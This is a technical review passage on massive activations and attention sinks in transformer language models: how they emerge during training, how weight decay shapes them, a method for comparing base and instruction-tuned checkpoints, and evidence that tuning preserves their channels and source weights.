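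McClendon and colleagues trained a 51-million-parameter model for 40,000 steps. In its fifth layer, the ratio climbed steadily to about 400, but the massive activation itself peaked near step 20,000 and then declined. The rising ratio in Pythia's middle layers therefore doesn't prove that their massive activations were still growing. The same researchers followed individual channels in Pythia-410M, and the three largest rose after step 16,000 and then declined mildly before the end of training.

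Massive activations aren't unusual in rising and then declining. In the small model, all 98 sizeable channels in the second layer did the same, as did 382 of 398 in the fifth. Larger channels tended to peak later, though with a lot of scatter, and the comparison leaves out any channel that would have peaked after step 40,000.

A peak followed by a decline would also explain a result from *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, where doubling the number of training tokens cut the final size of the largest activation by about half. However, comparing two finished models can't show how the size changed during training.

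### When attention sinks appear

Gu and colleagues followed attention sinks through the training of their 60-million-parameter model. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, after one to two billion tokens, and then spread to more heads. The timing and the final number both depend on the learning rate. In these runs, the researchers lengthened training to make up for smaller steps:

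| Learning rate | Training steps | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 10,000 | 23.44% | 3.79 |
| 0.0004 | 20,000 | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 16.81% | 3.68 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 6.29% | 3.67 |

The model with the lowest loss has the fewest sinks, so sinks aren't simply a by-product of better prediction. Batch size made little difference.

The amount of data also matters. When Gu and colleagues trained models on only 50 or 100 million tokens, repeating them for the same number of steps, fewer than 1% of heads developed a sink. They attribute this to the lack of data rather than overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text. The two are hard to separate here because these models began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when sinks would normally appear.

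Training data can also determine which token becomes the sink. Replacing the first token of every training sequence with a random one left the sink on the first token. When the first two tokens were both random, the sink mostly moved to the second, where 14.08% of heads had one, and only 1.98% had one on the first. When every sequence had the same token in third position, 69.64% of heads had a sink there and none had one on the first token.

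If the gradient account is right, sinks should form before massive activations grow. These studies can't test that prediction, because Gu and colleagues measured when sinks appeared in one model, while the studies of Pythia and the 51-million-parameter model measured when massive activations grew in others. A proper test would measure both in a single training run, with many checkpoints from the first few thousand steps.

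### Channels that other blocks read less

Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, asked why massive activations stay in the residual stream when every later block could subtract them. They attributed this to *read-blindness*, meaning that blocks give little weight to the channels carrying massive activations when they read the hidden state, though they still write to those channels.

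They score how weakly a matrix reads channel $k$ with

$$\mathrm{era}_k = \frac{1}{1 + G_k/\bar{G}}$$

where $G_k$ is the sum of the squared weights that the matrix applies to channel $k$, and $\bar{G}$ is the average of this sum over all channels. An average channel scores 0.5, and a channel that the matrix ignores completely scores 1. In four models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters, the massive channels typically scored between 0.70 and 0.78 for the matrix that computes attention values, and between 0.59 and 0.66 for the matrices at the entrance of the feed-forward block. The matrices that write to the residual stream scored about 0.5.

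"Blindness" is a strong word for this, because a score of 0.75 means the squared weights are a third of the average, and the figures come from whichever layer reads each channel least. Still, massive and ordinary channels differed almost completely in these matrices.

During training, the model began to read less from the massive channels before the feed-forward blocks began to amplify them. One interpretation is that a channel can grow once other blocks read little from it, since a large value there does less harm. The order alone doesn't establish this, and an experiment by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues complicates it. They retrained the 1.28-billion-parameter model with a value matrix constrained to read every direction equally. The massive activations shrank but didn't disappear, and other matrices, such as those of the feed-forward blocks, read less from the massive channels instead.

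McClendon and colleagues found something similar in LayerNorm's gains. In their small model, the gain for the largest channel fell from about 1.0 to 0.69 over training. The gains for the eight largest channels all ended between 0.65 and 0.84, while a typical channel had a gain of about 1.25.

### A different channel in every run

Which channel holds a model's largest activation, such as channel 1415 in LLaMA2-7B, must depend on whatever differs at random between training runs, such as the initial weights. If we shuffled a model's channels and rearranged its matrices to match, it would compute exactly the same function. Adam treats each weight separately, so it would also train the shuffled model in exactly the same way. Adam can therefore explain why large values settle in single channels, but not which channels they settle in.

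McClendon and colleagues confirmed this by comparing models that differ only in their *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator. These are the three largest channels at the sink token:

| Model | Seed | Largest channels |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410M | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410M | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |
| 51-million model | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
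| 51-million model | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |

The three Pythia runs have no channel in common. With 1,024 channels, three random draws would give this result about 97% of the time. The two smaller models do share channel 399, a match with a probability of only about 2% when there are 512 channels. By the shuffling argument, this must be a coincidence unless the two runs shared some random numbers. The seed also affected the number of sink channels, the layer where they first appeared and the position of the sink token.

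The channels that carry the largest activations are fixed early in a training run. In Pythia-410M, the three channels that are largest at the end of training were already the top three at about step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through. The 51-million-parameter model settled at about step 5,000 of 40,000, after its largest activation had moved from channel 221 to 308 and then to 207. The top three channels also stayed the same across ten unrelated passages of text, so they depend on the trained weights rather than the input.

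Researchers had seen much of this before anyone used the term "massive activation". In 2021, Olga Kovaleva and colleagues found that BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, depends heavily on a few unusually large LayerNorm parameters. In a smaller BERT they trained, these outliers emerged at about step 50,000. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) then examined checkpoints from a full-sized BERT run. Its outliers were in channels 218 and 674 at every checkpoint, whereas the original BERT has them in 308 and 381. Removing them clearly reduced accuracy only in checkpoints after step 80,000, out of 2 million. These outliers are weights, not activations, and BERT normalises its hidden states differently, but their channels also varied between runs and stayed the same within a run.

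### Late concentration

After the top channels are settled, the gap between them and the rest keeps widening. At step 16,000, the top three of Pythia-410M's 1,024 channels accounted for 55% of the squared length of the sink token's hidden state. By step 143,000, they accounted for 99%.

The ratio of the largest channel to the median shows little of this, because it had mostly levelled off by about step 10,000. Isolation, which measures the gap below the leading channels, kept growing to the end. A model can therefore have a very high ratio long before its massive activations form a separate group.

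The top three channels gained about 2.9 times what the remaining channels lost, so they didn't simply take over the others' share. The RMS of the whole hidden state also rose and then fell. The other channels faded at different times, and one that ranked fourth early in training later collapsed.

The leading channels also seem to jointly maintain the attention sink. At step 16,000, McClendon and colleagues set channels to zero throughout the network and measured the drop in the first token's average share of attention. Zeroing any one of the top three channels lowered that share by 0.004 to 0.015, while zeroing all three together lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. The test used a single text of 256 tokens. The other channels were also still substantial at that checkpoint, so a fully trained model may have less redundancy.

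No one knows why some large channels last and others collapse. McClendon and colleagues looked for a difference in the gradients of the weights that write to each channel, but the gradients were about as large for collapsing channels as for surviving ones. They also considered whether a model keeps only as many large channels as its attention sink requires, but in repeated runs of two smaller Pythia models, the number of surviving channels did not correlate with the total attention on the sink.

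### Weight decay and the height of the peak

AdamW, the usual version of Adam for language models, applies weight decay separately from the gradient:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\tilde g + \lambda w)$$

In this update, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\tilde g$ is the gradient after Adam's scaling, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay.

To test the effect of weight decay, McClendon and colleagues took a checkpoint of the 51-million-parameter model from near the peak and trained it for another 8,000 steps, once with weight decay and once without, keeping the data order and learning rate the same. Without decay, the median activation kept rising. With decay, it fell by 11% over the period they compared, and by 18% if the learning rate also declined as in the original schedule. Weight decay therefore causes the overall scale to stop rising and start falling. The evidence is weaker for the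 massive activation itself, which levelled off instead of falling when the learning rate was constant.

They then tried decay coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Stronger decay brought the peak of the massive activation forward and lowered it, with

$$m_{\text{peak}} \propto \lambda^{-1/2}$$

Four times the decay thus halves the peak. With no decay at all, the activation didn't peak within the period they observed.

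The exponent makes sense if two forces balance. Let $w$ be the weights that write to the massive channel, and assume the activation is proportional to their length. One AdamW step changes the squared length by about

$$\Delta\lVert w\rVert^2 \approx -2\eta\,\langle w, \tilde g\rangle - 2\eta\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term is growth from the gradient, and the second is shrinkage from weight decay. If the gradient's push along $w$ is proportional to $1/\lVert w \rVert$, then $-\langle w, \tilde g\rangle$ is a constant, $c$. Growth stops when $c = \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$, so the peak length is $\sqrt{c/\lambda}$.

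McClendon and colleagues chose this form of the push because it gives the exponent they had already measured, so the exponent can't confirm the form. Under this form, $\lVert w\rVert$ should also grow as the square root of the number of steps before decay matters much. They observed this growth, which is a better check.

But the same two results could arise without any push towards larger values. The formula leaves out a small positive term, $\eta^2\lVert\tilde g\rVert^2$, which would lengthen $w$ slightly at each step even if every update were perpendicular to $w$. The length of $w$ would again grow as the square root of the number of steps and level off at a value proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$. The scaling may therefore be a general effect of AdamW on weights.

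Measurements from Pythia-410M are better evidence that the optimiser actively drives the growth. For the largest channels, the raw gradient amounts to a growth rate of about 0.0001, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01. After Adam's scaling, the growth rate exceeds the decay for these channels but stays near zero for randomly chosen ones. The researchers had to approximate Adam's scaling from new text, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by taking a single training step from a fixed checkpoint. Weight decay opposed the growth, but the optimiser's accumulated state had a larger effect.

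None of this explains why the massive activation later declines. At a decay coefficient of 0.1, the length of $w$ grew from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation fell, so the weights produced less activation for their size, and McClendon and colleagues don't know why.

It's also uncertain whether the square-root rule holds for large models, because the decay experiments used only the 51-million-parameter model, which has no clear gap between its largest channels and the rest.

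### Why more weight decay can mean more sinks

Gu and colleagues' experiments with weight decay seem to contradict the square-root rule. In their 60-million-parameter model, moderately strong decay produced more attention sinks:

| Weight decay | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.20% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.08% | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 37.71% | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 6.13% | 4.23 |
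| 5.0 | 0.01% | 5.24 |

The last two models had trouble learning at all, so their lack of sinks is weak evidence. But between 0.1 and 0.5, the share of heads with a sink more than doubled, whereas under the square-root rule the peak activation would fall by more than half.

The results are compatible because Gu and colleagues counted heads with a sink, whereas McClendon and colleagues measured the size of an activation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* measured both in the same 7-billion-parameter setting. Without weight decay, the largest activation more than tripled, to over 12,000, but the share of heads with a sink did not increase. One would expect no increase if RMSNorm divides out the extra size.

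## How to compare a base checkpoint with its chat version

Pretraining determines which channels carry a model's massive activations, and instruction tuning then updates the same weights. Researchers compare the base and chat checkpoints to find out how instruction tuning affects these activations. The comparison is easy to get wrong because adding just one token at the start of the text can make a massive activation move to another token or vanish.

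### What "the same profile" can mean

Two activation profiles can match in five respects, and a chat checkpoint may match its base in some but not in others.

| Respect | Measure |
|---|---|
| Channels | Overlap between the two sets of massive channels |
| Tokens | Overlap between the two sets of sink tokens, on identical texts |
| Layers | Shift in the layer where the activations first appear, and in the one where they disappear |
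| Sign and size | Relative change in the signed mean |
| Dependence on input | Standard deviation across texts, divided by the size of the mean |

The overlap between two sets $A$ and $B$ is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index $J$ is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. For example, Oh and colleagues list the five largest entries of the spike layer's intermediate state in Mistral-7B-v0.1 at indices 7310, 8572, 2514, 1878 and 8693. The tuned version, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, has 2484 in place of 8693. The two lists share four of six distinct indices, so $J$ is 0.67, even though the three largest entries are the same and in the same order. A small change in magnitude can push an entry out of the top five, so it's better to end each set at a clear gap in magnitude than after a fixed number of entries. In LLaMA2-7B, that would leave just channels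 1415 and 2533.

Identifying the layer where massive activations first appear also requires a threshold, and half of each model's peak is a reasonable choice. In LLaMA2-7B, the values jump to nearly full size in layer 2, so almost any threshold gives the same layer. Oh and colleagues found that the largest values in Gemma-2 models rise gradually over many layers and then fall. For models like these, comparing the whole curve of the largest value against depth is safer.

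For channel $c$, with mean $m_c$ over many texts, the relative change is

$$\Delta_c = \frac{m_c^{\text{chat}} - m_c^{\text{base}}}{m_c^{\text{base}}}$$

The comparison should use signed mean activations, because the sign can differ between massive activations. Sun and colleagues report means of 2,556.8 and −1,507.0 for the two in LLaMA2-7B, while both are negative in LLaMA2-13B. If a sign changed between the base and chat versions, a plot of magnitudes would hide it, but later blocks would receive a different vector because RMSNorm preserves signs. A change from 2,500 to −2,500 gives a relative change of −2.

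The standard deviation is 5.5% of the mean for both massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, and about 1% for both in LLaMA2-13B. This measure is uninformative if every text starts with a BOS token, because the massive activations at that token are then the same in every text and their standard deviation is zero in both the base and chat checkpoints. Testing whether the activations depend on the input requires texts with different first tokens, or sink tokens that occur later.

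### BOS tokens and chat templates

Chat models usually receive a message inside a *chat template*, which uses fixed markers to show where each turn begins and ends. According to Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2*, the first instruction should begin with a BOS token. If someone runs the chat checkpoint in this format and the base checkpoint on plain text, the massive activations will be at the BOS token in the chat model and at the first full stop in the base model, even if tuning changed nothing.

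Oh and colleagues moved the BOS token around in several model families. These are the tokens with massive activations:

| Model | No BOS token | BOS token first | BOS token after the first full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | First token, first full stop | BOS, first full stop | First token, first full stop |
| Llama-3-8B | First token | BOS | First token, BOS |
| Mistral-7B | First full stop | BOS | First full stop, BOS |
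| Gemma-2-9B | None | BOS | BOS |

Gemma-2-9B is the easiest model to misread. Someone who leaves the BOS token out of the chat model's run could conclude that instruction tuning had removed the massive activations. In Llama-3-8B, a duplicate BOS token could create an extra sink. If both the template and the tokeniser add one, the second may well develop massive activations too.

For Mistral-7B without a BOS token, Sun and colleagues list massive activations at the starting token, whereas Oh and colleagues found none there. The positions of massive activations reported in two separate studies are therefore a poor basis for comparing a base model with its chat version.

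In LLaMA2-7B, the second sink is the first full stop or newline, so a newline in the chat template can become the second sink before the user's message begins. Some tokenisers add no BOS token, which makes the template's opening marker the first token. That marker may hardly appear in the pretraining data, so its embedding in the base checkpoint may be too little trained to produce massive activations. If the marker produces them in the chat model but not in the base model, tuning may have changed only the marker's embedding and not the spike layer.

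Both checkpoints should receive the same token sequence. Running them on plain text, and then on the same text inside the chat template, separates the effect of the template from the effect of tuning.

### Mismatched pairs

Sun and colleagues examined Mistral-7B before and after instruction tuning. They list Mistral-7B-v0.1 as the base model and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the tuned model. But according to Mistral AI's model card, the tuned model has a different base, Mistral-7B-v0.2. Compared with v0.1, v0.2 has a context window of 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000, a different position-encoding setting, and no sliding window to limit how far back a token can attend.

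It is easy to pick the wrong base for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. In the Hugging Face discussion *Was this model based of Mistral-7B-v0.2 from the start?*, users recall that the model card used to name v0.1 as the base and that Mistral AI changed the text but not the weights. Mistral AI's description on Microsoft Azure, *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0-2*, still named both v0.1 and v0.2 as the base in January 2026.

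If the two models have massive activations in the same channels, the comparison is still informative despite the version mismatch. Independent training runs produce massive activations in different channels, so v0.2 probably inherited its weights from v0.1, and the channels stayed the same through both the further training and the instruction tuning. A difference would be much harder to interpret, because it could come from instruction tuning or from the changes between v0.1 and v0.2.

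Matched base and instruct checkpoints are available for Mistral 7B. Oh and colleagues used v0.1 with Instruct-v0.1, and Mistral AI's documentation page *Mistral 7B* offers both kinds of weights for v0.2.

### Too few sentences

Sun and colleagues compared base and chat models by plotting the activations for a few short sentences. Such plots can show whether a massive activation has disappeared or moved to another channel, but not whether it has shrunk by 5%.

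"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" reports that the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B has a standard deviation of 141 across texts. If the base model reads one text and the chat model another, the difference between their values has a standard deviation of about 200, or 8% of the mean, so an apparent change of 10% could easily come from the choice of texts. With 100 texts for each model, the standard error of the difference falls to about 20, which is less than 1% of the mean.

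It is better to give both models the same texts, because the difference between chat and base can then be measured on each text. The mean of those differences shows how large the change is, and their spread shows how consistent it is. The texts also need to contain the tokens being studied, since a text without a newline can't show whether newlines still act as attention sinks.

### Why whole-vector similarity misleads

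Cosine similarity is a common way to compare two hidden states. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated vectors with thousands of channels.

Take two hidden states with 4,096 channels. Both have the values 2,622 and 1,547 in the same two channels, and everything else is 0.2 or −0.2 at random, with no relation between the two states. The shared channels contribute $2622^2 + 1547^2 = 9{,}268{,}093$ to the dot product. The other 4,094 channels add only about 164 to each squared length, and their products mostly cancel:

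$$\cos \approx \frac{9{,}268{,}093}{9{,}268{,}093 + 164} \approx 0.99998$$

The states agree in two of 4,096 channels, yet their cosine similarity is almost exactly 1. If all the other channels had opposite signs in the two states, the cosine similarity would still be 0.99996. Without the two shared channels, the original states have a cosine similarity of about 0.

Cosine similarity is nearly as bad at detecting changes in the massive activations themselves. If the chat model halved both of them, the cosine would again be 0.99996, because the vector would shrink but point in almost the same direction.

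Subtracting one state from the other has the opposite problem, because a small change in the massive activation can dominate the difference. If the value of 2,622 changes by only 2%, that channel contributes about 2,750 to the squared length of the difference, while all the unrelated channels together contribute about 330.

The simplest solution is to handle the massive channels separately, with the measures in the first table, and compute the cosine over the remaining channels. Leaving out the sink tokens also removes the massive activations, but outlier features can still dominate the comparison at other tokens. It may also discard useful evidence if the first few tokens are among those left out. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averaged the differences between tuned and original models at the first five positions of 10,000 unrelated texts,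 and those averages were enough to reveal the topic of the tuning data.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, recommend standardising each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$z_c = \frac{x_c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Standardisation can change the results considerably. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) measured the rank correlation between cosine similarities before and after standardisation. For LLaMA2, the correlation was 0.960 on one set of English sentences but only 0.650 on another, which put the phrases in a neutral context.

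Standardisation suits outlier features, which are large at many tokens, but it can fail for massive activations. Suppose a channel is 2,622 at one token and close to 0 at the other 4,095. Its standard deviation is about 41, so the massive activation is still 64 standard deviations from the mean. With two such channels and about 4,094 ordinary ones, two otherwise unrelated sink states would have a cosine similarity of about 0.67. The standardisation and the comparison of ordinary tokens should therefore both exclude the sink tokens. Both checkpoints also need the same $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$, such as those of the base model, because standardising each checkpoint by its own mean would erase any shift in the mean between them.

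Timkey and van Schijndel also suggest Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value with its rank. In the worked example, the two shared channels would raise this correlation by only about 0.002. However, rank correlation ignores the size of the massive activations, so it can only describe the rest of the state.

### Web text and instructions

The choice of text can decide whether a tuned model looks different at all. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. They recorded the last token's hidden state for each text in a collection and found the ten other texts with the closest states by cosine distance. Their similarity score is the average share of these neighbours on which two layers agree:

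$$\mathcal{M}_k(f,g) = \frac{1}{k\,|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big|\,N_k(x,f) \cap N_k(x,g)\,\big|$$

Here $D$ is the collection of texts, $k$ is 10, and $N_k(x,f)$ is the set of texts closest to $x$ according to layer $f$. If every state shares the same large component, all the distances shrink, but their order stays much the same, so the problem in the worked example affects this score less than it affects a plain cosine.

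Corresponding layers of the two models were similar at every depth on web text, but the later layers were much less similar on prompts that test how well a model follows instructions. Comparing the models only on web text would have missed most of the change.

These results suggest testing both kinds of text and recording both the layer where massive activations first appear (the spike layer) and the layer where they disappear. If tuning mostly alters late layers, it is more likely to change the blocks that cancel the massive activations than the spike layer. The evidence is indirect, because the results concern the last token of a text, which is rarely a sink.

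### How much difference is noise

Two chat models tuned from the same base with the same data and settings can still differ, because tuning involves random choices. Some of the difference between a base model and one tuned version therefore wouldn't appear in another tuning run.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured this variation. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a hidden state as a small set of active features. They linked features in an earlier layer to those active at the same time in a later one and kept the 10,000 strongest links. They defined the distance between two models as $1 - J$, where $J$ is the overlap between the two models' links.

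They then tuned the same base several times with different seeds. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers as instruction tuning does; DPO, which trains on preferences between answers; and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

| Model and method | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 |
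| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO (29 steps) | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 |

On Qwen3-1.7B, two SFT runs were more than half as far from each other as from the base. The effect of SFT is still clear, since every tuned model was farther from the base than any two reruns were from each other. For GRPO, the two ranges of distances overlap almost completely, so this measure didn't detect a change shared by all the runs. Such a change could still exist but be too small to distinguish from the noise.

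A few reruns can't support a strong statistical claim, however large the gap. If tuning moved a model no further than rerunning did, the base would behave like one more run. With $k$ reruns, each of the $k+1$ models would then be equally likely to differ most from the rest, so a p-value below $1/(k+1)$ can't be guaranteed. This limit is 0.2 with four reruns, and lowering it to 0.05 would take 19.

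Using different types of GPU can create a false effect. Chen, Le and colleagues first built the graph for the base on a different type of GPU from most of the tuned models. The number of DPO runs outside the range of the reruns then rose from 0 to 2 to 4 out of 4 as training continued, which looked like an effect of longer tuning. They withdrew that interpretation after building every graph on one type of GPU, which changed the counts to 3, 1 and 3.

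Measuring only the tuned model can mislead. In one comparison, a small group of features received an unusually large share of the links' total weight in both the GRPO model and its base model. Someone who measured only the GRPO model could have mistaken this concentration for an effect of reinforcement learning.

The distances in the table can't serve as a noise baseline for massive activations. The study used the last token of each text, so it mostly missed the sink tokens. Its SFT runs also trained small additions to the attention matrices only, leaving the feed-forward matrices that produce massive activations unchanged. A suitable baseline would require measuring massive activations in repeated tuning runs that update those feed-forward matrices.

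Outside researchers usually can't rerun the tuning of a released chat model. They can tune the base several times themselves, but the data should be broad. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* suggests that models tuned on a single topic may be poor stand-ins for chat models. In that paper, mixing pretraining text into the tuning data removed most of the traces that narrow tuning left.

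### A short protocol

1. Confirm on the model cards that the chat checkpoint comes from that exact base, and record both version numbers.
2. Collect at least 100 texts with varied openings, including web text, instructions, full stops and newlines.
3. Give both checkpoints identical token sequences, using the same hardware and numerical precision. Run plain text without a BOS token, plain text with one, and the full chat template as three separate conditions.
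4. Save the signed values of the largest channels at every layer and sink token.
5. Within each condition, calculate the five measures, using the difference on each text to estimate the change in size and its spread.
6. Compare the ordinary tokens separately, without the massive channels.
7. Tune the base several times if possible, and treat any difference no larger than the variation between runs as undetected, not as zero.

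## What instruction tuning preserves and what it changes

Chat models generally produce their massive activations in the same channels and the same early layer as their base models, using the same few weights. In some models, instruction tuning has changed which tokens carry massive activations and how many attention heads have a sink.

### The same channels and the same source weights

Sun and colleagues plotted the activations of LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B before and after instruction tuning, using short sentences without a BOS token. The values and positions of the massive activations stayed largely the same, and the only exception was in Mixtral. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, for example, they are still at the first token and the first full stop or newline. However, the plots were compared by eye, and the two Mistral-7B models come from different base versions.

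In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the two LLaMA2 models and Mistral-7B, but looked for extreme values in more places: the hidden states, the intermediate state, the matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ and the attention weights. The outliers looked much the same after tuning, except that those in the attention weights were weaker in Mistral-7B-Instruct. An and colleagues conclude that the outliers are rooted in the transformer architecture, but a chat model inherits its base model's weights, so the outliers would persist whatever their cause.

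Oh and colleagues made the most exact comparison. They gave ten pairs of models a BOS token, found the layer where the massive activations originate, and listed the five largest entries of that layer's intermediate state, which identify each model's massive weights.

| Base model, compared with its tuned version | Layer in both | Entries shared, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 | 5 |
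| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 4 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 10 | 5 |

The layer and the largest entry are the same in all ten pairs of base and tuned models. Where the lists of the five largest entries differ, the entry that dropped out ranked fourth or fifth in the base model. The intermediate state has thousands of entries, so two unrelated lists of five would almost never overlap. Oh and colleagues also plotted the largest activations against depth and found that the curves for base and tuned models were almost identical.

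These results suggest that instruction tuning also preserves the super weight in LLaMA2-7B. Yu and colleagues found this weight in column 7890 of $W_{\text{down}}$ in the second layer, where it writes to channel 2533. In both the base and the chat model, entry 7890 is the largest and channel 2533 has a massive activation. The chat model therefore probably uses the same weight, although the matching positions don't show whether tuning changed its value.

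Tuned models still depend on these weights. When Oh and colleagues set the five rows to zero in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model could only repeat the user's prompt. When they kept those five rows and zeroed the rest of both matrices, it still wrote an answer, though a different one from the unmodified model's.

If a chat model has massive activations in the same channels as its base model, that is good evidence that it inherited them, but weak evidence that their sizes stayed the same. In LLaMA2-13B, an activation in another channel would have to grow about fifteenfold to exceed the smaller massive activation, so tuning could change the sizes considerably without changing which channels have massive activations.

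### Super experts and reasoning models

Mixture-of-experts models show the same persistence. Su and colleagues searched for super experts, the few experts that produce the massive activations, in three base models and their tuned versions:

| Models | Super experts in both |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B | Layer 1, expert 68; layer 2, expert 92; layer 3, expert 82 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite and DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat | Layer 3, expert 54; layer 4, expert 38 |
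| Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1 | Layer 1, expert 3 |

They then added two later Qwen releases, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507. The second is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Both have the same three super experts as the base model.

The reasoning model is a useful addition because developers usually train such models with much more reinforcement learning than they use for ordinary chat models. At least in this family, the reasoning model's training left the source of the massive activations in place. The developers also used other kinds of training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

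Like a list of channels, a list of super experts can stay the same while the experts' outputs grow or shrink. A super expert must be in a layer that helps form massive activations, and its largest output must be in the top 0.5% of the model's experts and above a tenth of the overall maximum. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, that maximum is 744, so the cut-off is 74.4. The weakest of the three super experts reaches 430, so its largest output could fall by more than 80% before it dropped off the list.

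### The newline in Mixtral

Newlines carry massive activations in the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. Sun and colleagues found that they no longer do in Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, and left the cause for future work.

The expert that produces the massive activations doesn't seem to be the reason, since Su and colleagues identified the same super expert in both versions. But the expert's output depends on its input, which tuning could have changed in two ways.

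The first possibility is that the router, which selects two of eight experts for each token in each Mixtral layer, no longer selects the super expert for newlines. Newlines would then lose their massive activations even if the super expert's weights were unchanged. Comparing the router's scores for newlines in the two models would test this.

The second is that newlines still reach the expert but no longer trigger it. The expert's output grows roughly with the square of the cosine between the token's normalised input and the direction that triggers the expert. If changes in earlier layers lowered the cosine from 0.5 to 0.1, the output would be about 25 times smaller. A modest change in how the model represents a newline could therefore remove its massive activation.

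Either change could be related to how chat models use newlines. Sun and colleagues suggest that models store their constants at delimiters because these tokens carry little meaning, so little is lost. In chat answers, newlines separate list items, paragraphs and lines of code, so tuning may have made their hidden states carry more information. This is a guess, and the other two explanations don't depend on it.

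The loss of massive activations at the newline may matter little in normal use, because chat templates usually begin with a BOS token and the test sentences had none. When Sun and colleagues added one for the base version of Mixtral, some of the massive activations moved to it. In chat, the BOS token may therefore replace the newline as a site of massive activations in both versions.

### Fewer sinks in Mistral-7B

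Gu and colleagues compared the share of attention heads with a sink on the first token, using the same 30% threshold as in their training experiments.

| Model | Base | Chat | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47% | 92.88% | +0.41 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 91.69% | 90.94% | −0.75 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02% | 98.85% | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 88.34% | −9.15 |

Instruction tuning had little effect on the three Llama models, but in Mistral-7B the share of heads without a sink rose from 2.51% to 11.66%, which is about 94 more of its 1,024 heads. Gu and colleagues call the effect of instruction tuning insignificant, which is a fair description of the Llama models but not of Mistral-7B.

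A fixed threshold makes it hard to tell how much the sinks weakened. A head that gives the first token 31% of its attention in the base model and 29% in the chat model counts as a lost sink, while one that drops from 90% to 35% doesn't. The measure ignores every token except the first, so a sink that moved to a later token, such as a full stop, would also count as lost.

An and colleagues observed weaker attention outliers in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which suggests that at least some sinks weakened. They looked for tokens with unusually high total attention at any position, so they would still have detected a sink that had only moved. However, they don't report how large the decline was. If either study compared its instruct model with the wrong base version, differences between base versions could also explain part of the result.

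Instruction tuning can weaken an attention sink without changing the massive activations. If tuning changes the queries or the matrix that computes the keys, a head may give the sink token less attention. A base model and a chat model can therefore have the same massive activations but different attention patterns.

### Fine-tuning on a single task

Other kinds of fine-tuning can have larger effects on outliers. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight small models on five binary classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They used four seeds per task, which produced 20 fine-tuned copies of each model.

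Their outliers differ in kind from massive activations. They counted a channel as an outlier if its variance across sentences was at least five times the average. A massive activation is nearly constant across texts, so a channel with one can vary too little to meet this threshold.

These are their counts for six of the models:

| Model | Outlier channels before | Outlier channels in any fine-tuned copy |
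|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 8 |
| BERT | 2 | 62 |
| RoBERTa | 4 | 64 |
| Pythia-70M | 2 | 4 |
| Pythia-160M | 35 | 27 |
| Pythia-410M | 11 | 129 |

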